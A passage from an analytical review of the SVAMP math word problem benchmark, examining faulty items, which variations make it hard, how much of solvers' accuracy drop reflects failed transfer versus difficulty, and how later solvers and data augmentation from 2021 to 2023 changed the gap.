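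Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, estimated how common such faults are. They gave 300 SVAMP problems to a range of language models and checked by hand every problem that at least one model got wrong. They found 27 badly written problems and 3 with wrong answers, together 10% of the sample. This is a minimum, because they did not check problems on which every model agreed with the annotation.

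These faults matter most for strong solvers. Vendrow and colleagues attribute 77% of the language models' errors on SVAMP to faulty problems. The faults explain much less of the 2021 results. If a tenth of the problems are faulty and Graph2Tree would have solved all of them once corrected, its score would rise from 43.8% to about 54% at most, still far below 82.2%.

### Without the question or the word order

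Patel and colleagues repeated their two earlier experiments on SVAMP. With the questions deleted, Graph2Tree solved 30.8% of the problems, Seq2Seq 29.2% and GTS 28.6%, about half their accuracy in the same test on ASDiv-A. The researchers take this as a sign that the question matters more in SVAMP, as the dataset's design intended. If one problem asks about Jack's pens and another about Mary's, a solver given only their shared story has to produce the same expression for both, and at most one can be right.

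The solvers still made little use of the question. Including it raised Graph2Tree's score by 13.0 points on SVAMP, compared with 17.8 on ASDiv-A. Without the question, Graph2Tree kept 70% of its score on SVAMP, not much less than the 78% it kept on ASDiv-A. The low scores without questions therefore partly reflect the solvers' low scores on SVAMP in general.

On SVAMP, the network that ignores word order solved 18.3% of the problems with RoBERTa vectors and 17.5% without them. Always choosing the most common template would solve 11.7%. The same network had solved 51.2% of ASDiv-A with RoBERTa vectors, so the one-word shortcuts that worked there help little on SVAMP.

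Patel and colleagues conclude that a solver needs the context of each word to do well on SVAMP. Seq2Seq's score of 40.3% with RoBERTa, whose word vectors depend on the surrounding words, supports this. When trained from scratch, however, Seq2Seq led the order-free network by only 6.7 points, so it had not learned to use word order well. The experiment also doesn't show that SVAMP is free of shortcuts, because the order-free network had no chance to learn shortcuts specific to SVAMP.

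### Which variations are hardest

To see which variations made SVAMP difficult, Patel and colleagues removed one type at a time and recalculated the best solver's accuracy on the remaining problems. If accuracy rises, the removed problems were harder than the rest. The change also reveals how well the solver did on the removed problems themselves. If A is its accuracy on all 1,000 problems, n the number removed and Δ the change, then

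accuracy on the removed problems = [1000 × A − (1000 − n) × (A + Δ)] / n.

For example, Graph2Tree solved 438 of the 1,000 problems. Without the 255 inverted problems, its accuracy was 33.6%, or about 250 of the remaining 745. It must therefore have solved about 188 of the 255 inverted problems, or 74%. The last column of the table comes from this formula and is accurate to about one percentage point.

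| Type of variation | Problems | Change when removed, points | Accuracy on this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same object, different structure | 325 | +7.3 | 29% |
| Different object, same structure | 69 | +1.5 | 24% |
| Different object, different structure | 74 | +1.3 | 28% |
| Add relevant information | 264 | +5.5 | 28% |
| Change information | 149 | +3.2 | 26% |
| Invert the operation | 255 | −10.2 | 74% |
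| Add irrelevant information | 281 | +6.9 | 26% |
| Change the order of objects | 107 | +2.3 | 25% |
| Change the order of phrases | 152 | −3.3 | 62% |

The change in accuracy from removing a variation depends on how many problems have it, so the change is a poor guide to difficulty. Removing "same object, different structure" raises accuracy by 7.3 points and removing "different object, same structure" raises it by only 1.5, even though Graph2Tree did slightly worse on the second type. Seven of the nine types are about equally hard, with accuracy between 24% and 29%.

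Inverted problems are the main exception. Patel and colleagues explain that most of them are almost indistinguishable from problems in ASDiv-A. Inverting a multiplication problem yields an ordinary division problem. If the seed problem is to find how many oranges are needed for 6 glasses at 2 oranges per glass, the inverted problem is to find how many glasses can be made from 12 oranges at the same rate.

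This explanation is probably right, but ASDiv-A may not have been the only source of practice. Inverting a subtraction problem often produces a question about the starting amount or the amount of change. ASDiv-A has fewer than 20 problems labeled with each of these types, so Patel and colleagues left them out when choosing seeds. MAWPS includes AI2, which does contain such problems, including the one about how many kittens Liz gave to Joan.

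Patel and colleagues don't explain the 62% on problems with reordered phrases. Some of these problems are also inverted, because the writers reordered phrases last and included problems they had already varied. The question still comes at the end, so this change is milder than moving the question to the front, which hurt Graph2Tree badly in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues. Inverting a problem or reordering its phrases also adds no extra number for the solver to misuse.

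Because problems can have several labels, these percentages do not isolate the effect of each variation. A problem with a new question and an irrelevant number counts toward both types, and either change could have caused a solver's error. Comparing problems that have only one variation would have been more informative.

The overall score depends heavily on the mix of variations. Inverted problems make up a quarter of SVAMP but about 43% of Graph2Tree's correct answers. The best score of 2021 would have been 33.6% instead of 43.8% without the inverted problems, and 57.5% without the problems that have a question-sensitivity variation.

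### A repetitive test that is hard

Problems in SVAMP are worded more alike than those in the corpora the solvers trained on. The table compares SVAMP with these corpora by corpus lexicon diversity (CLD), a measure from Miao and colleagues based on each problem's closest match in its corpus.

| Set | CLD | Equation templates | Average operations | Graph2Tree's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 0.26 | 39 | 1.78 | 88.7%, cross-validation |
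| ASDiv-A | 0.50 | 19 | 1.23 | 82.2%, cross-validation |
| SVAMP | 0.22 | 26 | 1.24 | 43.8%, transfer |

SVAMP has the lowest lexical diversity of the three datasets but is by far the hardest, which contradicts Miao and colleagues' conclusion that low diversity makes a test easy. Patel and colleagues therefore reject lexical diversity as a reliable measure of a dataset's quality. They suggest that diversity in the structure of problems may matter more.

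CLD fails here because it compares the problems' texts but not their solutions. One family of SVAMP problems is about birds on a fence, joined by more birds and sometimes by storks. Three of its questions ask how many birds there are now (6 + 4), how many there were at first (5 − 4), and how many more storks there are than birds (6 − (3 + 2)). The shared words lower the CLD but do not help a solver that copies the expression of a similar problem.

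SVAMP is consistent with the narrower claim that repetition inflates cross-validation scores. In cross-validation on MathQA, a solver can train on a near copy of a test problem. The solvers tested on SVAMP had trained on none of its variations, so similarity among the test problems could not help them. Miao and colleagues also expected a test problem to be easy if the training data contains a similar one, but that holds only if the two have the same solution. Sundaram and colleagues therefore consider lexical overlap desirable when it is planned, as in SVAMP, though they warn that it often makes a dataset less useful.

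Low diversity is also a problem for SVAMP. Its 1,000 problems come from only 100 seeds and cover far fewer situations than 1,000 unrelated problems would. If the problems were independent, Graph2Tree's 43.8% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. If a solver always got all the variations of a seed right or all of them wrong, SVAMP would be no more informative than a test of 100 problems, and the standard error would be about 5 points. The true standard error is somewhere in between, so Graph2Tree's 2.8-point lead over GTS could easily be chance.

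The families also make it risky to divide SVAMP at random. ChilleD, a user of the data-sharing website Hugging Face, posted a copy, also called *SVAMP*, with 70% of the problems for training and the rest for testing. If the split is random, as its description suggests, nearly every test problem has variations of the same seed in the training part, so the test score of a solver trained on that part is not comparable with the 43.8% reported in 2021.

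## How much of the fall on SVAMP is failed transfer and how much is difficulty

Graph2Tree with RoBERTa vectors solved 82.2% of ASDiv-A in cross-validation but 43.8% of SVAMP. The 38.4-point fall reflects both failed transfer and the greater difficulty of SVAMP. The most direct way to separate the two is with a target-trained score, which is the solver's score after it also trains on some SVAMP problems.

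### Training on SVAMP as well

Patel and colleagues measured this score in 2021. To avoid the problem with random splits, they built the folds from the seeds:

1. Divide the 100 seeds into five sets, with each problem type spread almost evenly.
2. Make one fold from each set, containing every SVAMP problem that came from its seeds.
3. For each fold, train on the other four folds plus all of MAWPS and ASDiv-A, then test on the fold left out.

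The best solver reached about 65%. If the points it regained had been lost through failed transfer, and the points still missing reflect difficulty, the fall divides as follows:

- failed transfer: 65 − 43.8 ≈ 21 points
- difficulty: 82.2 − 65 ≈ 17 points

One of several assumptions behind this reading is that the best solver was Graph2Tree, which Patel and colleagues don't state. If it was GTS, the two parts would be 24 and 16 points.

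A second assumption is that the kind of training data mattered, not the amount. One of the folds, which the Hugging Face user sethapun shared as *cv_svamp_augmented_fold0*, has about 3,930 training problems and 206 test problems. Roughly 790 of the training problems must be the rest of SVAMP, which leaves about 3,140 from the two older corpora. That is fewer than the 3,591 in the 2021 paper, but it matches the release notes, in which Patel and colleagues list 1,921 MAWPS problems and 1,217 ASDiv-A problems, or 3,138 in total. *Learning to Reason Deductively* (2022) and *Learning Multi-Step Reasoning by Solving Arithmetic Tasks* (2023) also give 3,138 as the size of the standard training set for SVAMP.

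The target-trained solver thus had about a quarter more training data. A fairer comparison would have added 790 ordinary problems to the other solver's training set. The extra problems would probably have helped little, since a solver trained on about 980 ASDiv-A problems scored 82.2% on ASDiv-A, while one trained on more than 3,000 problems from the two older corpora scored only 43.8% on SVAMP.

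The third assumption is that training on 790 SVAMP problems prepares a solver for SVAMP as well as training on 980 ASDiv-A problems does for ASDiv-A. This is doubtful, because the SVAMP problems are variations of only about 80 seeds. With more varied examples the solver might have scored above 65%, so some of the 17 points may be due to a lack of useful training data.

The 21 points may also be too high an estimate of failed transfer. The same small team wrote all five folds, using the same nine types of variation. A solver could learn the team's habits, for instance that the third number in a story is often irrelevant, without getting better at reading stories in general. Testing the target-trained solver on Perturb, Roy and Roth's set of edited problems, would have helped check this, but Patel and colleagues report no such test.

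### Moving between ordinary corpora

We can judge whether 21 points is a large loss by comparing it with what Graph2Tree lost between two ordinary corpora. It solved 82% of MAWPS when trained on ASDiv-A, and 73% of ASDiv-A when trained on MAWPS.

The transfer gap, measured from the cross-validation score on the training corpus, is 0.2 points in the first direction and 15.7 in the second. But MAWPS is easier for Graph2Tree, which scored 88.7% there in cross-validation, 6.5 points more than on ASDiv-A. We can remove this difference in difficulty by comparing two solvers on the same test corpus, one trained on problems from that corpus and the other trained on another corpus.

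| Test corpus | Training includes that corpus | Trained elsewhere | Loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 88.7% | 82% | 6.7 |
| ASDiv-A | 82.2% | 73% | 9.2 |
| SVAMP | About 65% | 43.8% | About 21 |

The two ordinary losses are similar. Most of the asymmetry in the transfer gaps therefore comes from the difficulty of the corpora:

- ASDiv-A to MAWPS: 6.7 − 6.5 = 0.2 points
- MAWPS to ASDiv-A: 9.2 + 6.5 = 15.7 points

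When Graph2Tree is trained on the harder corpus and tested on the easier one, the easier problems raise its accuracy by almost exactly as much as the change of corpus lowers it. In the other direction, the harder problems add to the loss. A transfer gap near zero is therefore weak evidence that a solver transfers well.

The remaining asymmetry is 2.5 points. ASDiv-A may be slightly better training material because its problems are less repetitive, even though MAWPS has more problems. But Patel and colleagues give the results as whole percentages from what appears to be one run in each direction, so 2.5 points is too small a difference to rely on.

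They also don't say whether the solver used RoBERTa vectors in the cross-tests. The table assumes it did. If it learned its word vectors from scratch, the right comparison scores are 83.7% and 77.4%, and the losses shrink to 1.7 and 4.4 points.

The cross-tests probably understate how much performance drops when solvers move to an unfamiliar source, because the two corpora may share material. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) describes a search for near copies across several collections of problems, defined as pairs that share more than half of their words and two-word sequences. By this test, about 70% of the training problems in the paper's version of MAWPS had a near copy elsewhere in MAWPS or in ASDiv-A. The researchers removed around 2,500 problems to make the filtered version, MU-NLPC's *Calc-mawps*. They don't report how many of these matched ASDiv-A and how many matched only other MAWPS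 problems, so the effect on the cross-tests is unknown.

Graph2Tree lost two to three times as much accuracy on SVAMP as it did in an ordinary change of corpus. Unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain the larger drop, because SVAMP's names and objects come largely from Graph2Tree's training data. SVAMP also breaks patterns that MAWPS and ASDiv-A share.

### Problems with more numbers

SVAMP stories often contain an extra number. Patel and colleagues report Graph2Tree's accuracy separately for problems with two, three and four numbers, but not how many problems are in each group. We can work out each group's share from the overall scores.

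On SVAMP, accuracy was 78.3% for two numbers and 25.4% for both three and four. If p is the share of problems with two numbers, then

78.3p + 25.4(1 − p) = 43.8,

so p is about 35%. In a direct count of the first 71 problems in *Calc svamp*, 20 have two numbers, 38 have three and 13 have four. That puts the two-number share at 28%, close enough to 35% for so small a sample, and suggests that three-number problems outnumber four-number ones by about three to one.

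The overall score on ASDiv-A implies that at least 68% of its problems have two numbers. The exact share depends on how many problems have four numbers. There are probably few, because no ASDiv-A expression has more than two operations, so a fourth number would usually be irrelevant. Assuming 4%, as in the table, gives a two-number share of 69%, and assuming 10% would raise it only to 71%.

| Numbers in the problem | Share of ASDiv-A | Share of SVAMP | Accuracy on ASDiv-A | Accuracy on SVAMP | Difference, points |
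|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 69% | 35% | 93.3% | 78.3% | 15.0 |
| Three | 27% | 49% | 59.0% | 25.4% | 33.6 |
| Four | 4% | 16% | 47.5% | 25.4% | 22.1 |

Problems with three or more numbers are much harder for Graph2Tree even in its home corpus, and SVAMP has about twice the share of them. To see how much this matters, we can calculate what the solver would have scored on SVAMP if SVAMP had ASDiv-A's mix:

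0.69 × 78.3 + 0.31 × 25.4 ≈ 62%.

That is 18 points above the real score. The other 20 points of the fall remain even with the same mix.

We could equally give ASDiv-A the mix of SVAMP:

0.35 × 93.3 + 0.49 × 59.0 + 0.16 × 47.5 ≈ 69%.

Now the mix accounts for only 13 points, and 25 remain. In general, if aₖ and sₖ are the shares of problems with k numbers in ASDiv-A and SVAMP, and Aₖ and Sₖ are the accuracies, the same gap can be written in two ways:

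gap = Σ (aₖ − sₖ) Sₖ + Σ aₖ (Aₖ − Sₖ)

gap = Σ (aₖ − sₖ) Aₖ + Σ sₖ (Aₖ − Sₖ)

The first sum in each line is the effect of the mix, and the second is the loss on problems with the same count of numbers. The results differ because Graph2Tree's accuracy falls most on three-number problems, which are also more common in SVAMP. About 5 points come from this combination and can't be assigned to one cause by arithmetic alone. Averaging the two results gives about 16 points for the mix and 23 for the rest, but the range is more informative.

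A solver that matched Graph2Tree's ASDiv-A accuracy at each count of numbers in a problem would score about 69% on SVAMP, close to the roughly 65% that the target-trained solver scored. SVAMP's mix of counts could therefore explain 13 of the 17 points attributed to difficulty. Patel and colleagues don't break down the 65% by count, so we can't check whether it does.

### Numbers that the solver should ignore

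Problems with the same count of numbers can still pose different tasks. For example, the solver may need all three numbers in the expression for one story but have to leave one out for another.

About 23% of ASDiv-A problems need two operations and so usually use three numbers. About 31% have three or more numbers, so only around a quarter of those should contain a number the solution doesn't need. In SVAMP, the share of problems with three or more numbers that contain an unneeded one is closer to two thirds. According to *Learning to Reason Deductively*, 44.5% of all SVAMP problems contain a number that the annotated expression doesn't use, compared with 6.5% in MAWPS.

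That paper's own solver builds an expression one operation at a time by scoring pairs of numbers. Its best version with RoBERTa solved 63.6% of the SVAMP problems in which every number is used, but only 27.0% of those with unused numbers. It scored 47.3% overall, and would have scored about 61% if only 6.5% of SVAMP problems had unused numbers, as in MAWPS.

The extra numbers thus lowered this solver's accuracy by about 14 points. Its accuracy fell by 44.7 points in total, from 92.0% in cross-validation on MAWPS, so most of the fall has other causes. Even on problems without unused numbers, its accuracy was 30 points lower on SVAMP than on MAWPS.

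Whether those 14 points count as difficulty depends on how we define difficulty. *A Meaning-based Statistical English Math Word Problem Solver* (2018) treats irrelevant numbers as a source of difficulty, alongside the number of operations and the way the text describes the quantities. It also treats them as a test of understanding, since a solver that knows what each number stands for should be able to ignore Dorothy's pencils when the question is about Jack's.

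However, training on MAWPS does little to teach a solver this, because MAWPS problems nearly always require every number. Using every number is a shortcut that fails on SVAMP, so some of the effect of the mix, which our calculation counts as difficulty, is also failed transfer. The 13 to 18 points are better described as the part of the fall that comes with having more numbers in the story, whether through difficulty or failed transfer.

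Two-number problems provide cleaner evidence of failed transfer, because few of them can contain an irrelevant number. Graph2Tree still lost 15 points on them.

### The seeds are in the training data

All these estimates are open to the objection that SVAMP is not an independent sample of word problems, because all 100 seeds were in Graph2Tree's training data. This overlap could raise Graph2Tree's accuracy, since it was trained on the same names, objects and situations, or lower it, since many variations look like a training problem but need a different expression.

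Training Graph2Tree on ASDiv-A without the 100 seeds would have shown which effect was stronger. Patel and colleagues don't report this test, and we can't tell from the target-trained model's score either, because that model was also trained on all the seeds.

*Calc-X and Calcformers* provides an indirect check. It trains language models, called Calcformers, to pass their arithmetic to a calculator. The training problems come from other collections, and the paper uses ASDiv-A and SVAMP only for testing. The table gives accuracy in percent.

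| Language model behind the Calcformer | ASDiv-A | SVAMP | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-L | 55.6 | 34.4 | 21.2 |
| T5-XL | 66.8 | 44.7 | 22.1 |
| Flan-XL | 72.5 | 46.7 | 25.8 |

These solvers scored 21 to 26 points lower on SVAMP than on ASDiv-A, even though ASDiv-A was not their home corpus and their calculator training didn't include the seed problems. A solver's score can therefore fall sharply even if it hasn't memorized the seed problems.

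This suggests that SVAMP is harder than ASDiv-A for solvers in general, perhaps by more than 17 points. But the extra difficulty may be avoidable. The Calcformers' training problems may also have taught them to use nearly every number in a story, in which case they would fail on SVAMP for the same reason as Graph2Tree. The Calcformers also scored lower than Graph2Tree on ASDiv-A, so the drops in points are hard to compare. They kept 62% to 67% of their ASDiv-A accuracy on SVAMP, while Graph2Tree kept 53%.

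The dependence on seeds also limits what we can infer from the 43.8% about ordinary use. If a teacher gave Graph2Tree a worksheet from a new publisher, most of the problems would not be derived from its training data. The losses of 7 to 9 points between MAWPS and ASDiv-A are probably a better guide here than the 21 points on SVAMP, though material shared by MAWPS and ASDiv-A may make them too low.

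### Faulty problems

Another objection is that some of the lost points come from errors in the test. In one SVAMP problem, you have 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, and there are 28 cookies and 86 candies in total. The question is how many bags of cookies you have. The annotated answer is 2, which is the number of cookies in each bag, so a solver that correctly answers 14 is marked wrong.

In another SVAMP problem, Nell gives away some cards and has "415 baseball cards and Ace cards left". The question is how many more baseball cards than Ace cards she has, and the annotated expression is 415 − 149. But 149 appears nowhere in the text and can't be worked out from it. The writer probably left it out by mistake.

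Vendrow and colleagues found faults in 10% of their SVAMP sample. They also examined 442 problems from SingleOp, SingleEq and MultiArith, three of the corpora in MAWPS, and found that 21 were badly written and 3 had wrong answers, or 5% in all. Because the older problems have faults too, only the difference between the two rates can widen the gap in scores. The study did not examine ASDiv-A.

If 10% of SVAMP were faulty and the solver got every faulty problem wrong, removing those problems would raise its score from 43.8% to 48.7%, and the target-trained score from 65% to about 72%. Failed transfer would then account for about 24 points instead of 21, and difficulty for about 10 instead of 17.

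This is an extreme case, because solvers certainly get some faulty problems right, and one trained on SVAMP may even learn its writers' mistakes. ASDiv-A probably contains some faulty problems as well. If 5% of its problems were faulty and the solver missed all of them, excluding them would raise its cross-validation score to about 87%, and the part of the fall left for difficulty would be about 15 points instead of 10. In both calculations, correcting for faulty problems reduces the share of the fall due to difficulty and slightly increases the share due to failed transfer.

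## 2021–2023: Better solvers and more training data

Graph2Tree with RoBERTa scored 38.4 points lower on SVAMP than in cross-validation on ASDiv-A, and failed transfer probably accounts for more than half of that difference. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers tried to close this gap with better solvers and better training data. New solvers raised both scores but left the gap almost unchanged, and paraphrased training problems widened it. The gap narrowed clearly only when the training data also included familiar stories that needed a new equation.

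### Three attempts at a better solver

At each step in building an expression, DeductReasoner, the solver from *Learning to Reason Deductively*, considers every pair of numbers and every operation. It gives each combination the score

Score(a, b, op) = s(a) + s(b) + s(a op b) + s(stop),

where trained networks supply each s, and the last term depends on whether the solver stops after this step. For Isabel's bouquets, (66 − 10) / 8, the first step should be 66 − 10. The solver adds the result to its list of numbers and updates the vectors of the others to take account of it. It can then divide the new number by 8 and stop.

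With RoBERTa, DeductReasoner solved 45.0% of SVAMP. Two hand-written rules raised this to 47.3% and raised the BERT version's score from 35.3% to 42.3%. One rule forbids combining a number with itself, and the other forbids negative intermediate results. The researchers added them after noticing that neither occurs in SVAMP's expressions, so 45.0% is the better measure of transfer. Even with the rules, the solver did only about as well as Graph2Tree on problems with one operation (52.0% against 51.9%). Its advantage came from problems with two operations, where it solved 32.1% and Graph2Tree solved 17.8%.

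*Learning Multi-Step Reasoning by Solving Arithmetic Tasks* trains existing solvers on bare arithmetic before training them on word problems as usual. A program generated 85,000 arithmetic exercises from 84 equation templates with up to three operations. In a typical exercise, "A=1. C=3. A+B=C. B?", the solver has to write the calculation of B as short lines of code. During the arithmetic training, the language model inside the solver stays fixed and only small added modules change, which protects the model's knowledge of English.

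Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ATHENA*, built a solver that keeps many partial expressions at once. It starts with the numbers in the story and alternates between two moves:

1. Form the negative and the reciprocal of each expression it has kept.
2. Add or multiply pairs of expressions.

After each move, a network scores the new expressions against the story and the earlier results, and the solver drops those that score below 0.5. For Isabel's bouquets, the solver could form −10 and 1/8, then 66 + (−10), then (66 − 10) × 1/8. It stops when an expression fits the question well enough or when it reaches a fixed number of moves.

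### Both scores rise together

Leaderboards list DeductReasoner at about 85% on ASDiv-A and 47.3% on SVAMP, the version with arithmetic practice at 87.5% and 48.9%, and ATHENA at 91.0% and 54.8%. The gaps between the two scores are 37.7, 38.6 and 36.2 points, respectively.

The first pair combines scores from two papers. *Learning to Reason Deductively* has no ASDiv-A score. The 85.0% comes from *Learning Multi-Step Reasoning by Solving Arithmetic Tasks*, which pairs it with 45.0% on SVAMP, the score without the hand-written rules. That makes the gap 40.0 points. Kim and colleagues got 83.1% when they ran the same solver on ASDiv-A, which reduces the gap to 38.1 points. A two-point difference between gaps can therefore come from a rerun alone.

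The table gives accuracy in percent. RoBERTa comes in two sizes, base and large.

| Solver | RoBERTa | ASDiv-A, cross-validation | SVAMP, transfer | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph2Tree | Base | 82.2 | 43.8 | 38.4 |
| DeductReasoner, as compared with the next row | Base | 85.0 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| DeductReasoner with arithmetic practice | Base | 87.5 | 48.9 | 38.6 |
| DeductReasoner, as compared with ATHENA | Base | 83.1 | 45.0 | 38.1 |
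| ATHENA | Base | 86.4 | 45.6 | 40.8 |
| DeductReasoner, as compared with ATHENA | Large | 89.1 | 50.3 | 38.8 |
| ATHENA | Large | 91.0 | 54.8 | 36.2 |

The ASDiv-A scores range over nine points, but the gap between ASDiv-A and SVAMP scores is always between 36 and 41 points. Arithmetic practice helped RobertaGen, a simpler solver, much more than it helped DeductReasoner, but did not narrow its gap. RobertaGen rose from 72.1% to 81.8% on ASDiv-A and from 30.3% to 39.8% on SVAMP, so its gap went from 41.8 to 42.0 points. This makes sense because the exercises contain no stories, so they can make a solver better at combining numbers without teaching it to notice details such as who received an object.

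ATHENA's lead over DeductReasoner on SVAMP comes mostly from the larger RoBERTa. With the base size, ATHENA beat DeductReasoner by 3.3 points on ASDiv-A but only 0.6 on SVAMP, about the standard error of its repeated runs. The large size added 9.2 points to ATHENA's SVAMP score and 5.3 to DeductReasoner's. In later runs in *Learning to Reason Deductively*, replacing RoBERTa with the largest version of DeBERTa, another pretrained language model, also raised DeductReasoner's SVAMP score, by 14.7 points to 63.6%. Without ASDiv-A scores for these runs, we can't tell whether the gap between the two datasets narrowed.

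The gap between ASDiv-A and SVAMP accuracy stayed nearly constant in percentage points, but SVAMP accuracy rose from 53% of ASDiv-A accuracy with Graph2Tree to 60% with the larger ATHENA. The improvement looks smaller when measured by errors. The larger ATHENA makes about half as many errors as Graph2Tree on ASDiv-A (9.0% versus 17.8%), but only about a fifth fewer on SVAMP (45.2% versus 56.2%).

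### Paraphrases that keep the equation

Data augmentation enlarges a training set with automatically edited copies of its problems. *Practice Makes a Solver Perfect* uses edits that are supposed to leave the equation alone. A language model first rewords the question in seven ways. A second edit then changes the rest of the problem by one of these methods:

- translating it into Russian and back, or through German and French
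- moving the question to the front
- swapping names, such as Edd for Sally
- replacing words with synonyms
- blanking out nouns and adjectives near the numbers and letting a language model fill the gaps

For each original problem p, the method keeps the candidate c with the highest

Score(c) = similarity(c, p) × [L(c) − L(p)] / L(p),

where L is the solver's loss, which is high when it gives the correct equation a low probability. Suppose the loss on the original is 0.5. A paraphrase with a similarity of 0.9 and a loss of 1.0 scores 0.9, while a closer one with a similarity of 0.95 and a loss of 0.6 scores only 0.19. The method keeps the first, which says nearly the same thing but is harder for the solver.

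On MAWPS, paraphrases selected this way raised the accuracy of Graph2Tree with BERT from 88.7% to 93.5%, while randomly chosen ones raised it only to 89.5%. The formula can also favor paraphrases that no longer fit their equations, because those have a high loss too. Human raters judged that about 90% of the edits they checked kept the equation. *Data Augmentation with In-Context Learning and Comparative Evaluation* (2024) includes a faulty synonym replacement. Fred's sister "borrowed" 3 of his 7 dimes in the original and "lent" them in the edited copy, which reverses the loan but leaves the equation as 7 − 3.

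The table shows scores in percent before and after augmentation with all the methods combined.

| Solver | ASDiv-A, cross-validation | SVAMP, transfer | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 70.6 → 78.2 | 37.5 → 40.2 | 33.1 → 38.0 |
| GTS | 80.3 → 85.9 | 39.6 → 41.3 | 40.7 → 44.6 |
| Graph2Tree | 82.7 → 86.3 | 41.2 → 43.8 | 41.5 → 42.5 |

Each solver improved more on test problems from its training corpus than on SVAMP, so the gap between the two scores widened. Some of the improvement on the training corpus may come from training on near copies of the test problems. *Practice Makes a Solver Perfect* doesn't say whether paraphrases of a test problem could be in the training folds.

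The gains on SVAMP are small because the edits keep each problem's equation. If "gave" always goes with subtraction in the training data, the paraphrases also require subtraction, even when they say "handed over" instead. A solver that always subtracts gets all the added problems right, so training on them does not correct it and may even extend the shortcut to more words. Only a story in which someone receives the objects and the answer requires addition would expose the error, and an edit that keeps the equation cannot turn a subtraction problem into one.

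Paraphrases can still keep a solver from relying on particular names or on the position of the question, which probably explains why SVAMP scores rose at all. But because these paraphrases have to keep the numbers as they are, they never add an irrelevant number for the solver to ignore, although doing so would not change the equation. More than a quarter of SVAMP problems have such an added number.

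### Edits that change the equation

*RODA* (2020) had already predicted limited gains from paraphrasing, since losing a single keyword can make a word problem unsolvable. It instead reverses the problem, making a number given in the story the unknown. *Textual Enhanced Contrastive Learning for Solving Math Word Problems* (2022) later used such reversed problems as negative examples, to teach a solver that nearly identical texts can need different equations.

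Li, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic-based Data Augmentation for Math Word Problems*, tested a similar edit on Math23K, the Chinese corpus. In one of their problems, a store has 390 kilograms of pears, which is 40% less than its apples, and the question is the weight of the apples:

390 / (1 − 0.4) = 650.

The edited version states that there are 650 kilograms of apples and asks for the percentage:

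1 − 390 / 650 = 0.4.

They also swapped objects, such as bananas for pears, without changing the equation. Math23K itself gives solvers little practice with similar problems that have different equations. At most 15% of its training problems closely resemble another in this way, and those that do tend to be short, with hardly any story.

The researchers then wrote a test of 380 problems with many such pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after they added both kinds of edited problems to the training data.

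| Solver | Ordinary Math23K test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 66.1 → 71.2 | 30.0 → 53.2 |
| GTS | 75.6 → 76.1 | 33.2 → 53.2 |
| Graph2Tree | 77.4 → 77.0 | 30.3 → 52.4 |

The extra data cut the difference between Graph2Tree's scores on the two tests from 47.1 to 24.6 points. Its score on the ordinary test fell slightly, so that test alone would not have shown the benefit. Li and colleagues also used a stricter score, which counts a problem as solved only if the solver also solves all its near twins. Graph2Tree rose from 11.4% to 40.9% on that measure.

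The experiment has two weaknesses. The same people designed the edits and the test, and at least some test pairs use exactly the edit that the solvers were trained on. In one pair, the first problem gives the number of wheels on a motorcycle and asks for the total, and the second gives the total and asks for the number on each motorcycle. The new test also has no separate scores for the two kinds of edit, or for back-translation, which made almost no difference on the ordinary test. Still, a gain this large is hard to explain by edits that only replace one fruit with another.

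### New combinations of known operations

A solver can also fail on problems from its own corpus if they combine familiar parts in a new way. Roy and Roth showed this in 2015 by holding out pairs of operations. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Compositional Generalization in Math Word Problem Solving*, did it by dividing MAWPS so that the training and test sets have similar parts but different combinations. The parts here are numbers, grouped by the words around them, and the combinations are pieces of expressions that join them. The difference in combinations is

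D = 1 − Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of combination i in the training and test sets. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no combination in common. A random split of MAWPS has a D of 0.09. The new split has 0.77, with almost no difference in the parts themselves.

GTS solved 76.9% of the test problems in the random split and 48.4% in the new one. A basic sequence-to-sequence solver fell from 74.5% to 36.5%, and GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers trained on the same problems, fell from 62.2% to 31.9%. These losses of 28 to 38 points are about as large as those on SVAMP, even though the training and test problems come from the same source. But the two splits have different test problems, so some of the loss may come from harder problems, and the method deliberately looks for an unfavorable split.

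Lan and colleagues built a synthetic set from Math23K to see which combinations solvers get wrong. GTS solved 96.9% of held-out problems that resembled its training data but only 7.9% of the test problems. Its accuracy was 2.9% when the problem needed an expression longer than any in training, such as n1 × n2 / n3 after training on n1 × n2 and n1 / n2 separately, and 51.3% when the expression had appeared in training but never with that kind of story. SVAMP mostly tests the second case, because it has few long expressions and many stories that need a different expression than they did in training.

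Their own remedy recombines training problems, for instance by replacing a number in one problem with the story of another. It raised GTS's score by 15.6 points on the synthetic set but by only 1.4 on the new split of MAWPS. Recombination seems to help most when the missing combinations follow simple rules, as they do in a program-generated set.

### Exercises written by a language model

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Let GPT be a Math Tutor*, had a large language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, write new problems for a much smaller solver:

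1. Before training, the language model writes about 20 new problems for every training problem, and the researchers add them to the training set.
2. It writes about four more per problem for an exercise book, which serves to test the solver.
3. After 10 and again after 20 passes through the training data, the solver attempts the exercise book.
4. For each exercise the solver gets wrong, the language model writes four new training problems. Two keep the solution and change the wording, and two keep most of the wording and change the solution.

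In one example, a school has some girls and boys, more girls join, and the question is how many more girls than boys there are now. The generated problem keeps the story but changes the question to the number of girls. SVAMP contains the same sort of change, made by hand.

The solver combines the GTS decoder with one of three encoders. Liang and colleagues tested it on SVAMP in both 2021 settings. For the target-trained setting, they added four fifths of SVAMP to the training data. For the transfer setting, they used only original training problems from MAWPS and ASDiv-A. All scores are percentages.

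| Encoder and training | ASDiv-A, cross-validation | SVAMP, target-trained | SVAMP, transfer | Transfer gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (no pretraining) | 71.4 | 45.0 | 30.8 | 40.6 |
| LSTM, with exercises | 86.9 | 67.1 | 53.4 | 33.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 81.2 | 69.2 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| RoBERTa-base, with exercises | 90.9 | 81.5 | 68.6 | 22.3 |
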